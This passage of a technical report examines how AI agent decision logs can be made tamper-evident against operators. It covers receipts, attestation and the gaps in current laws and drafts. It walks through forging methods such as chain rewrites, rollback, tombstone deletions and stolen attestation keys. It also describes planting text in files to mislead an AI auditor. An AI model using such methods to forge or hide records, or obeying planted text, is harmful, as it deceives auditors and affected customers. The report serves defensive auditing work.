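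Comparing the log with payment records doesn't work for decisions that change nothing outside the firm. If the agent refuses a refund, no payment appears on any statement, so the firm could leave the refusal out of its log. The customer can hold a second record instead. The firm could send a signed, numbered receipt for every request before deciding it, and the auditor could check that each number has a recorded outcome. If the log had no matching entry, the customer's receipt would prove the omission.

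Some channels will remain unrecorded, so Sardianos and colleagues want the operator to seal and publish a statement before the system starts, listing the channels it records and those it knows it does not. A court could then distinguish evidence the operator never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

### Services that collude or decline to take part

A second writer, such as the payment processor, can help the firm by signing a false receipt, and nothing in the receipt will reveal it. Figuera proposes comparing the records of several services. A real purchase might involve a shop, a processor and a delivery company, and a false one would need help from all of them. This is less useful for a simple refund, which may involve only the processor and the customer's bank. The customer's own statement is then the best check, because the customer has a reason to notice money that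 never arrived.

Getting services to take part at all may be harder. In May 2026 Figuera reported that no service had adopted Sello and that none had a reason to. Services might adopt it if a regulator required receipts, payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or customers paid more for services that issued them.

Operators don't have to wait for this, because many services already keep suitable records. Payment processors keep records to settle accounts, and mail providers keep delivery logs. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies without asking it to adopt a new protocol. These records are weaker evidence than signed receipts, because the company holding them could change them later. They may also expire before a dispute begins. The operator's contract with each service can require the service to keep its records for as long as the operator keeps the decision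 log, and to give an auditor direct access.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

One company may hold the only known copy of a record, as Tesla did after a 2019 crash that led to a lawsuit. The car was a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. According to Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcript, the car packaged its sensor and vehicle data into one file, uploaded it to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy.

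Tesla said it could not find the file. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), the company searched its servers for the car's identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the data. Tesla later turned out to have the data. The jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million in damages against it, and the company said it would appeal.

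The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, The Spokesman-Review reported, but ordered the company to reimburse costs it had caused the plaintiffs. Electrek goes further and describes Tesla's conduct as years of deception. For anyone judging a log, the cause of the failure matters less than the mistaken conclusion that the data did not exist. Even an honest search of the operator's index that finds nothing does not prove that a record never existed.

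A receipt could have shortened the dispute. If Tesla's server had returned a signed hash of the uploaded file, and the car had passed that receipt to its owner, the plaintiffs could have proved from the start that Tesla had received the data. They would still have needed Tesla to produce the file's contents.

### The reversed payment in the Horizon case

The Post Office case in England concerned accounting records that led the Post Office to blame the wrong people. The records came from Horizon, the branch accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the postmaster who ran the branch responsible. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) considered whether errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. The agreed questions for the trial included whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete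 branch transactions without the postmaster's knowledge.

In October 2012, a customer at a branch in Lepton paid a telephone bill of £76.09, and Horizon also recorded a reversal of the payment. The Post Office's management data attributed the reversal to the postmaster. He paid the £76.09 the Post Office demanded, but denied making the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. The audit data, a separate store of what people had actually entered in branches, showed that he had not made it.

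The false entry was complete, well formed and attached to a name. It would have passed verification in a hash-chained log, and an auditor who accepted a single recorded violation as proof would have blamed the postmaster. Fraser also found that the possibility of remote access made the management data less reliable. He concluded that the Post Office should consult the audit data whenever it was in dispute with a postmaster, especially before a prosecution.

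Fujitsu both ran Horizon and kept the audit data, so it was not an independent second writer. The audit data was still a better record because it captured what people typed at the counter, and nobody was supposed to be able to change it afterwards. Asking the telephone company whether it had received the £76.09 might have provided an outside check on the payment, but not on who had reversed it.

The Post Office had access to this better record but was reluctant to use it. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and internal documents suggest the charge may have discouraged some requests. Fraser did not accept the cost as an excuse. An operator of an AI system can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance that anyone accused because of a log entry can have it checked against the second record at the operator's expense.

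## Using hardware attestation to check the recording software

When no second writer sees a decision, a verifier has only the recorder's log. The operator runs the recorder's machine and could install a version of the recorder that leaves out refunds the operator wants to hide. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they are running, which gives an outsider evidence that the operator has not replaced the recorder.

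### How the hardware identifies a program

A trusted execution environment is part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside the isolated part.

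Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the procedure for AMD's chips. If the refund firm runs its recorder in such a virtual machine, an auditor can check it as follows:

1. As the machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip hashes each page of memory it loads. If pᵢ is the content of page i and aᵢ its address, the running digest is dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(pᵢ) ‖ aᵢ). The real calculation also includes each page's type and permissions. The final digest is the measurement.
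2. The auditor sends the recorder a random number, called a nonce.
3. The recorder requests a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data, including the nonce.
4. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement and the recorder's data. Its signing key comes from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture.
5. The auditor checks the signature, the nonce, and the certificates that link the signing key to AMD.
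6. The auditor compares the measurement with the value expected for the genuine recorder, and checks that debugging is off.

The measurement is therefore the head of a hash chain over the loaded software. The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report.

The last step depends on where the auditor gets the expected value. According to *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), the auditor can calculate it independently from a published program file, or from public source code if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces identical files. If the recorder is secret, its developer supplies only the expected value, and a match shows merely that "something with this digest is running".

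Imamura proposes a remedy that keeps the code secret. One protected program compiles the source code and signs the source's hash together with the measurement of the compiled program. A second runs automated checks on the source and signs the same hash together with the findings. Anyone can inspect these two programs, and the auditor uses the shared hash to match their signed outputs. A developer could still run many checks and disclose only the favourable ones, so the auditor should specify the checks in advance. Imamura's prototype covers only the second program, which ran a standard security scanner on Python code. Such a scanner would not show whether a recorder stores every decision.

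On AMD's chips, the measurement also covers only what the machine loads at launch. Asad and colleagues note that it excludes disks mounted later and code downloaded over the network. If the recorder is on an ordinary disk, the operator could replace it without changing the measurement. An auditor should ask whether the recorder is part of the measured starting image. If it isn't, the machine can use a Linux feature to record the hash of each file it opens and include those hashes in the evidence.

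### What attestation adds to a log

Attestation can tie the log's signing key to the recorder's code. When the recorder starts, it creates a key pair inside the protected environment and includes a hash of the public key in its attestation report. The auditor then knows that the program whose measurement appears in the report holds the private key, which the operator's staff cannot read.

A hardware security module also hides its key, but it signs any hash that an authorised program submits. An attested recorder can calculate the hashes itself and sign only those. If an employee changes record 3 of the refund log and recomputes the chain, they cannot get the recorder to sign the new head, 192. The auditor can confirm this by reading the recorder's source code. The auditor can also check in the code that the recorder creates its first key internally and erases old keys, which a firm using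 forward security could not otherwise prove.

The extra work doesn't have to slow a recorder much. Shepherd and colleagues measured 430 to 625 log entries per second on a small development board, though the protected log took about five times as much storage. They also cite an earlier system, SGX-Log, which added less than 7% to processing time on a server.

The operator should keep a report from each time the recorder started, because a later report doesn't show which software was running earlier. If a chip maker finds a flaw and revokes a firmware version, reports signed under that version stop verifying. Imamura proposes rerunning the attested computation on repaired hardware, but an operator cannot rerun a month of customer decisions. If the operator gets a receipt for each report from an outside party when the recorder starts, the receipts would at least show which reports existed before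 the flaw became exploitable.

### Bypassed recorders, faulty code and the chip maker

An unmodified recorder stores only what it receives, so attestation does not reveal omitted decisions or false inputs. Shepherd and colleagues criticise earlier designs for protecting entries only once they reached a server, because an attacker could change the entries on the device first. Their own design has a similar limit, since an attacker who controls the device's ordinary operating system can alter new entries before they enter the protected area.

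An operator can narrow this gap by putting the policy service and the recorder in the same protected environment. If the payment processor accepts only refunds signed by that environment's key, a refund that bypasses the recorder will fail. This requires the processor's cooperation and doesn't cover decisions that require no outside service.

The operator can also stop the recorder, because AMD's design does not prevent whoever controls the host from pausing a protected machine or turning it off. The verifier needs to know whether the agent can keep acting while the recorder is stopped.

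Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it works correctly. SWE-agent, the coding harness that left rejected replies out of its records, would have passed attestation, because the omission was in its normal code. Asad and colleagues make the same point about a backdoored program, which also produces a valid measurement. Someone has to examine and test the recorder before its measurement is useful as evidence that it works.

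The verifier must also trust the chip maker's manufacturing, firmware and key management. Researchers have used a software-only attack to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their attestation keys. They could then forge reports listing any firmware version for those chips, so rejecting old firmware would not have stopped a forger. A patch blocked the first step of the attack.

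### Restoring an older saved state

To survive a restart, a recorder has to save its key, record count and latest head in a file on disk. It can seal this file, which means encrypting it so that only the same program on the same chip can open it. Sealing doesn't show whether the file is the newest one, so the operator can restore an older saved state, an attack called rollback.

Suppose the operator copies the sealed file when the refund log has two records and a head of 969. The recorder then adds the 450-dollar refund and signs head 233. The operator stops the recorder, restores the old file and restarts the recorder. The operator then submits a 45-dollar refund, and the genuine recorder signs head 828 for record 3. Submitting the last two refunds again brings the head to 192, as in the full rewrite. If the operator controls the recorder's clock, the times can look right too. A fresh attestation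 report will still pass, because the nonce shows that the report is new but doesn't show whether the saved state is current.

AMD's hardware detects a host that replays old memory contents while the virtual machine is running, but it treats disks as untrusted. The recorder therefore needs its own defence against rollback, such as a monotonic counter, which is a number held in hardware that can only increase. Before signing each new head, the recorder raises the counter and stores the new value in its sealed file. In the example, the restored file would hold 2 while the counter stood at 3, so the recorder would stop.

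A crash can cause the same mismatch if it comes after the recorder raises the counter but before it saves the file. The operator then needs a recovery procedure, but a procedure that accepts the older file would make rollback possible again. A safer procedure requires an outside party to confirm the last head. The counter must also be kept where the operator can't reset or replace it.

The numbers in the log don't solve the problem, because restoring the saved state resets them too. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos and colleagues also have the recording software continuously publish its Merkle roots to a transparency log, where a second version of record 3 would conflict with the first. A witness would also refuse the second version, so it can replace the counter for records covered by a countersigned checkpoint, without relying on the operator's hardware.

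### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat these protections with a cheap device attached to a server's memory. All three require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under 1,000 dollars | The key that signs attestation reports |
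| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 1,000 dollars | Attestation keys and other secrets in protected memory |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team worked, and the figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the threat to newer DDR5 memory. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That would be a serious obstacle for an outsider, but an operator already has that control on its own server.

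An operator who stole an attestation key could sign a report falsely identifying any program as the approved recorder. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that SGX and TDX are exposed to this attack because they hold the attestation key in main memory. On AMD's chips, an operator who read the protected memory could still find the recorder's own signing key, which is enough to forge the log.

The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access, and that it would not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

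Existing fixes are partial. AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for the kind of memory fault used in the earlier BadRAM attack and includes the result in its reports, but Battering RAM got past such defences. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but lists both among the processors TEE.fail affects. Sakurai traces both attacks to a weakness in how current chips encrypt memory and considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for new hardware that removes the weakness.

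### Who has physical access to the machine

Attestation shows which software is running but not where the machine is. Flashbots, an organisation that uses this hardware to process blockchain transactions, warns that an operator could produce a valid report from a server in a basement. AMD's design is meant to protect against the host's software administrators, but it assumes that the company housing the machine won't attack it physically. An operator with its own server room fills both roles, so if someone accuses it of falsifying a log, the attestation is reliable only if the operator hasn't physically attacked the machine.

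A threat model that includes attestation must therefore specify who hosts the recorder. If the recorder is on the operator's premises, attestation is still useful against remote intruders and employees who can't open the server room. It is weak evidence that the operator itself hasn't tampered with the recorder, because a thousand dollars of attack equipment may cost the operator far less than losing a lawsuit. Imamura recommends a host with no reason to attack either side, such as a cloud provider. An AI company that is also a cloud provider would need to rent from a competitor.

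The verifier then needs evidence that the machine belongs to that host. In Sakurai's scheme, the host signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of each of its chips, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the attestation evidence, so a report from another machine won't match. Even a stolen attestation key doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The comparison added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel's hardware.

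Intel has developed a similar statement of ownership for its own chips, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead combines the attestation report with a second report, from another security chip that the cloud provider vouches for. Flashbots now supports checks that a machine belongs to Google Cloud.

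For a decision log, the certificate must come from the neutral host, because any organisation can use Sakurai's scheme to certify its own machines. A certificate signed by the operator would only confirm that the operator has physical access to the machine. The scheme also assumes that nobody tampered with the machine before the host acquired it.

### An AI auditor inside the hardware

The same technology can protect an auditor's program. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes running an AI auditor in a trusted execution environment so that it can examine private files without revealing them to whoever requested the audit. Rowstron tested the idea on software code but expects it to work on other data. A regulator could use it to check whether the reasons given for large refunds fit the firm's policy, without reading customers' details.

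The firm first hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The hardware then signs a report covering the auditor program's measurement, its newly created public key and the session's limits. The regulator asks questions, and the auditor program searches and reads the files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. The firm and the auditor program both sign a hash chain that starts with the file list and adds every request and reply. The auditor program also signs a certificate for each answer.

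The certificate links an answer to a known auditor program and a fixed set of files. It doesn't show that those files are the complete log, but an ordinary program in the same environment could check this by recomputing the log's head and comparing it with the regulator's anchor. In the version Rowstron tested, the hardware report would not cover the AI model, because the auditor program sent material to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on outside servers. A smaller model could run inside the protected environment, but Rowstron found that frontier models currently perform better.

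Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 published research projects, then replaced each project's paper with a randomly chosen wrong one. The system correctly answered "no" all 42 times when asked whether the code implemented the wrong paper or had produced its results. Three other questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete and tested. Swapping the paper still changed 18 of the 63 answers to these questions, so an attested answer can be unreliable. The test computer lacked the necessary hardware, so Rowstron emulated the protected environment and its attestation.

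Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal verification tools, TLA+ and Tamarin. The TLA+ check covered every state of a model in which the files' owner could present two versions of a file, replay old signatures or try to forge a certificate. In that model, the regulator never accepted an answer unless the signed chain covered everything the auditor had read. The Tamarin check assumed an attacker who controls the network. It confirmed that the attacker cannot obtain the files, that accepted answers come from a genuine auditor session, and that the owner cannot disown a transcript it signed.

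These proofs assume that the hardware is sound, so they don't protect against an owner who has extracted its attestation key. They also don't establish that the AI model answers correctly. An owner might trick the auditor by planting text in a file that tells it to answer "true". The owner would have to plant the text before the audit, because the file hashes are fixed by then. If the auditor read the text, the signed transcript would include it.

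The regulator may not be able to read that evidence. The auditor encrypts the full transcript with the owner's key, so the regulator receives a copy that only the owner can open. Before agreeing to the audit, a regulator could require a second copy encrypted for a court.

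## What audit laws, standards and drafts leave out

Witnesses, second writers and attested recorders all take money or effort, so many operators will adopt them only if a law, a standard or a customer requires it. Few laws, standards or drafts do. The EU AI Act requires the companies behind high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but its logging articles don't require any defence against tampering. Most technical drafts for AI agents require a hash chain or some unspecified form of tamper evidence, and leave outside anchors optional. General security standards require more in a few places than the texts written for AI.

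### Comparing the texts with the attacks

The AI Act is the only law in the table below. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems that many companies also follow. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a company's safeguards against published criteria. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, published in December 2025 by the software security non-profit OWASP, lists risks with advice on each.

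The remaining texts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and it creates no legal duty. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail defines a record format. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) defines a package that holds the log of one agent session and a program to check it. AI Identity Management System (AIMS) comes from an IETF working group and covers how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), from a project called AUDIT, describes how several organisations could keep linked records of one agent's work.

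In the table, "required" means anyone following the text must have a defence that could expose the attack. "Optional" means the text recommends or permits one, and "none" means the cited provisions contain no such defence.

| Text | Full rewrite | Truncation | Key compromise | Collusion | Split view | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | None | None | None | None | None | Recording required (12(1)), but no check for gaps |
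| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-9 and AU-10 | Required for high-impact systems (AU-9(2)) | Required for high-impact systems (AU-9(2)) | None | None | None | None |
| SOC 2, CC6.1, CC7.2 and CC8.1 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| OWASP 2026 list, ASI02 | Optional | Optional | None | None | None | None |
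| AIMS, section 11 | Required in general terms | Required in general terms | None | None | None | None |
| Agent Audit Trail, August 2026 | Optional (3.2, 13.1) | Optional (8.3, 13.1) | Optional (3.2) | None | None | Optional (5.2) |
| AIVS | Optional (8.2) | Optional (8.2) | Optional (8.2) | None | None | None |
| AUDIT architecture | Optional (3) | Optional (3) | Optional (3) | Optional, and only for the recorder (4.4) | Optional (8) | Required, unless a service refuses to record (4.1, 8) |

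### What the AI Act requires of a log

Article 12(1) of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. As Shaw notes, Articles 19(1) and 26(6) require providers (the companies that develop the systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) to keep these logs for at least six months. Both articles apply to logs that the provider or deployer controls, so the party holding the evidence may later be a suspect.

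Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment of 8 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Sharif's revision of 19 August 2026 still gives August 2026 as the starting date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. Operators should therefore check the law before relying on a draft's summary.

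The refund firm's agent probably falls outside both annexes, in which case Article 12 does not apply to it. A bank's AI system that decides on consumer loans would probably fall under Annex III, which includes assessments of creditworthiness. If the bank wrote each decision to a plain text file on its own server and kept the file for six months, it would appear to meet the recording and retention duties in the three articles.

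If the bank later rewrote the file, it would break the law, because it would no longer be keeping the logs that its system generated. But the articles require nothing that would let an inspector detect the change. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it does not cover a bank that alters its own log.

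The six-month minimum also permits deletions that can hide improper ones. On 1 September the bank may delete everything from before 1 March, unless another law requires it to keep the records longer. The remaining chain then begins with a record whose previous hash matches nothing in the file. If that record is from 3 March, a verifier may be unable to tell whether the bank made no decisions on 1 and 2 March or deleted the records from those days along with the expired ones. An operator that deletes old records should keep an outside checkpoint marking exactly where the remaining log begins.

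Two technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is the logging part of a European framework for trustworthy AI. The European standard could have more legal effect, because the Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an officially recognised European standard. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that in September 2026 the ISO standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was under approval, though either status may have changed since. Its researchers could not read either text, so neither has marks in the table.

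Sharif's draft nevertheless lists ways it claims to meet both standards. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the lifecycle of AI systems, but the title in ISO's project record is about logging. Operators should not treat the list as evidence of compliance.

### How little "tamper-evident" can mean

Section 11 of AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Developers often call a plain hash chain tamper-evident, but the refund log that an employee rewrote to end at head 192 is also a valid chain. The requirement protects against a full rewrite only if developers read it as requiring someone else to hold a checkpoint.

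*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of an agent's records. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the scale runs from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. The grades quickly identify logs with no protection, but their order is unreliable when the operator is the suspect. If the refund firm rewrites its log and signs it, the log earns the top grade. An unsigned chain whose head the firm emails to its payment processor every hour gets a lower grade, even though the processor's copy would expose the rewrite.

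An auditor can correct for this by noting, beside the grade, who outside the operator holds a checkpoint. The worksheet in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* does this for an invented firm, listing the agent's log as signed and hash-chained, with no checkpoint held by anyone outside the operator.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian's *Audit trails for accountability in large language models* (2026) extends the audit trail by linking tamper-evident records of a language model system to governance records such as approvals, waivers and attestations. An auditor could use these links to find out who accepted a known risk. But an operator that controls the whole trail can rewrite a waiver as easily as any other record, so the governance records need outside checkpoints too.

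The hash chain in AIVS misses some simple edits. Each row's hash covers seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. It doesn't cover the action's inputs or outputs. A refund's amount would normally be among the inputs, so someone could change 450 dollars to 45 without changing any hash. Stone's claim that changing any field is detectable is therefore wrong for inputs and outputs.

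The draft's verification procedure has another gap. It recalculates the hash of each row and checks the signature on an overall session hash read from a separate file, but it never recalculates the overall hash from the rows to see whether the two match. If the procedure is followed as written, a forger without the signing key could rewrite or shorten the log, keep the old signature, and pass verification. A careful developer would add the missing comparison, but an auditor should confirm that it is there.

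AIVS also makes the signature optional, and it puts the public key and the checking program in the same package as the log. This packaging lets anyone with Python run the check offline, but a verifier who does so relies on the operator for the log, the key and the program. In a dispute with the operator, the verifier should obtain the key and the program independently.

Stone says that AIVS does not prove that the recorded inputs and outputs really occurred, that the times are correct, or that the public key belongs to any particular party. To address the timing problem, Stone recommends adding timestamps from an outside authority. Such a timestamp on the session's overall hash would also serve as an anchor. Stone does not list actions that the agent never logged among the limits. Elsewhere the draft claims "completeness", meaning that nobody has inserted or deleted actions in the chain,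 but a reader could easily take it to mean that every action was logged.

### Deletions that a verifier accepts

The Agent Audit Trail requires a hash chain, but its erasure procedure lets someone remove a record without the chain failing. When a person requests erasure of their data under the GDPR, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the identifier, time and previous hash but drops the content. The tombstone's hash differs from the original's, so the next record no longer matches. Sharif solves this by storing the original hash in the tombstone, which allows verifiers to accept the break.

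An insider could use this to hide a decision. In the refund log, an employee replaces record 3 with a tombstone containing its old hash, 233. Record 4 still holds 233 as its previous hash, so the later records and the head, 37, stay the same. The log still matches even an outside anchor for "five records, head 37".

No hash in the chain covers the tombstone, so the employee can also write any date and reason for the deletion. The tombstone keeps any signature from the original record, but that signature covers the erased content, so it cannot authenticate the new text.

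*aiAuthZ* handles erasure more safely because it records each redaction as a new entry in the chain, where later hashes and anchors cover it. An auditor examining a log in Sharif's format should match every tombstone to an erasure request. The operator could also invent the requests, so the auditor should contact some of the people who supposedly made them.

### A recorder independent of the agent but not of the operator

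The March 2026 version of Sharif's draft had no rule about who writes the records. The August version grades systems on five trust levels, L0 to L4, by how strongly an agent proves its identity. At L0 and L1, the agent may write its own log. From L2 upward, the draft recommends a recorder independent of the agent, on the grounds that it has no incentive to omit or alter records.

This reasoning works if the agent is the suspect. But the draft's examples of independent recorders include a gateway in front of the agent and a program running beside it, and the operator would normally run both. An operator that wants to hide a refund can configure its own gateway to drop the record.

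Signatures are optional at every level, and the draft recommends outside timestamps only from L3 up. An operator can therefore comply fully with the format while its own agent writes an unsigned chain to its own server. Such a log has the same weakness as logs in research designs that assume an honest operator, but its compliance with a published format may reassure customers.

Kühlewind and Birkholz deal with the operator more directly, writing that an agent's accountability requires an independent auditing service and warning of collusion when the agent's host also runs the recorder. They propose either using an independent recorder or registering the records with a transparency service, which runs a transparency log.

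However, their draft lets a system use attestation, transparency logging, both or neither, depending on how strong its auditors want the evidence to be. Each agent's operator may also store that agent's records, although the draft states that this requires more trust in the operator. An operator that used neither mechanism and stored its own records would have little more than an ordinary log.

This architecture addresses split views more fully than the other texts do. It calls for a deployment that must withstand a compromised transparency service to register its records with several services and check that those services agree. Kühlewind and Birkholz also name three problems they do not solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion across all the roles, and the alignment of the model behind the agent.

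*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) builds on SCITT, an IETF framework for registering signed statements in transparency logs. In its format, the agent's operator issues the records, but an independent "evidence custodian" runs the log and applies rules about the hash chain, time order and sequence gaps. Like a witness, the custodian could refuse a rewritten history. But the operator still decides what to submit, so a refund it never numbered would leave no gap in the sequence. This version of the draft expired in October 2026.

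The IETF had not taken on the AUDIT work as an official project by late November. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, applied in May for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting that helps the IETF decide whether to form a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July. Drafting continued after that, as the architecture's revision dates from 7 September and Shaw cites related drafts from August to November. Shaw also describes AUDIT as a birds of a feather session that is "not yet a working group", so it is unclear whether a session took place after the refusal. For now, an operator that builds to one of these drafts should expect the format to change.

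### Actions that never reach the log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events but doesn't require anyone to check for missing ones. The technical drafts differ mainly in how much operators should record and when.

AIMS lists seven fields as the minimum for an audit record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that they include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that recorded "refund" five times without any amounts could meet that minimum, even though nobody could use it to check how much was refunded. OWASP does better in its advice on tool misuse (ASI02), where it asks operators to log such arguments. It also recommends immutable logs but leaves open who should hold them.

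For high-risk systems, Sharif's August version requires the agent's recorder to write one record before and one after each action that moves money or changes outside data. A first record without a second points to an action, such as a refund, that somebody approved but that may never have gone through. This does not help if the operator suppresses both records.

The Agent Audit Trail also starts a new chain for each session, with no hash linking it to the previous one. An operator can therefore delete an entire session without breaking any chain, unless a record in another session refers to it. To guard against this, a verifier can obtain a signed list of sessions from the operator at regular intervals, or ask for one chain containing the final hash of every session.

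According to Shaw, revision 11 of the draft, from November 2026, adds signed completeness statements. If the refund firm signs a statement that its March log is complete, and the payment processor's list then shows a sixth refund, the customer can show a court a specific false statement signed by the firm. But the statement does not show that the log is complete. Zhang's *What an Agent Audit Record Can and Cannot Establish*, another draft cited by Shaw, describes completeness as a question that "no check of records can answer".

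The AUDIT architecture offers a practical remedy because the services an agent calls also keep records, which show each request as the service received it rather than as the agent reported it.

International Standard on Auditing 315 distinguishes completeness from "occurrence", meaning that recorded events happened. To test completeness, financial auditors have long started from independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, and traced them into the company's books. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that standards for agents adopt a similar practice. Each deployment would name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

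### Where general security standards demand more

Control AU-9 in NIST SP 800-53 requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated staff if it detects any. NIST supplements the control with numbered enhancements and includes some of them in its baselines, which are sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

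| Enhancement | What it requires | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Write the log to hardware-enforced, write-once media | None |
| AU-9(2) | Regularly store the log on a physically different system or component | High |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the log's integrity with cryptography | High |
| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | Moderate and high |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting chosen records | None |

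The AI-specific texts mostly omit the defence in AU-9(2), which is to keep a copy of the log on another system. If the refund firm did this, an employee who rewrote the log would also have to alter the copy. The AI Act's logging articles require no separate copy, and Sharif recommends separate storage only for each session's final hash. AU-9(5) would also make the attack harder, because the employee would need an accomplice to delete the originals.

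AU-9 is still weak against the operator itself, because both systems can belong to the same organisation.

AU-10, which is in the high baseline, requires irrefutable evidence that a particular person or process performed an action. Its enhancements tie information to the identities of those who produced or reviewed it, and preserve a chain of custody. This could help show which employee approved a refund. But the organisation chooses which actions the control covers, so an auditor should check that those actions include the kind of decision in dispute. If a key is stolen, AU-10 also does not establish which signatures the thief made.

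AU-5(4), an optional enhancement outside the two controls in the table, makes a system shut down or restrict its operation when logging fails. For an AI agent, this would resemble the fail-closed setting that Shaw tested.

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, NIST's draft on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves entire systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step or an execution policy. An operator that designs an agent's decision log from this template alone would therefore miss protections that NIST already recommends for other systems.

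SOC 2 leaves more to the company, which chooses its own safeguards to meet broad criteria. Sharif maps the Agent Audit Trail to the criteria on access (CC6.1), monitoring (CC7.2) and changes to systems (CC8.1), and argues that a hash-chained trail satisfies the monitoring criterion. None of the three criteria requires a hash chain, an outside copy or a second record. A favourable opinion in a SOC 2 report therefore does not by itself show that the company's logs would survive any of the six attacks, so a customer needs to check which safeguards the accountant tested.

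### The case for general wording

Legislators have good reasons not to name a particular mechanism. Technology changes faster than law, as the SEC found with a record-keeping rule it wrote with optical discs in mind. A statute that required a specific hash function or blockchain could force operators to keep using it after researchers found a weakness.

The burden of protecting logs also varies. Writing each decision to disk before the system answers limits how many decisions it can make, and anchoring the log on Ethereum every hour could cost about $60,000 a year. A large bank might be able to afford that, but a small charity with an AI booking assistant could not. Graded schemes such as NIST's baselines allow stronger protection for a loan decision than for a film recommendation.

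Some defences can reduce the privacy of people other than the operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering a record in a transparency log reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time, even if the log holds only a hash. The identifiers that link records across services could also let those services correlate a user's activity. Their draft suggests using a different identifier for each service or encrypting the identifiers for particular auditors. A law that required every operator to publish log entries without such measures could harm the people it was meant to protect.

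There is also disagreement about what a system should do when it cannot write a record. Shaw cites one IETF draft under which tools that only observe an agent should generally let it continue. Delaying a refund is usually acceptable, but if an AI system alerts hospital staff when a patient deteriorates, stopping it because the log is full could be worse than losing a record.

### The case against leaving defences out

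These are strong arguments against requiring a particular technology, but they do not justify failing to state what a defence must achieve. The cost argument also does not apply to every defence. Emailing a signed checkpoint to a business partner costs almost nothing, discloses no records and exposes later rewriting of the records it covers.

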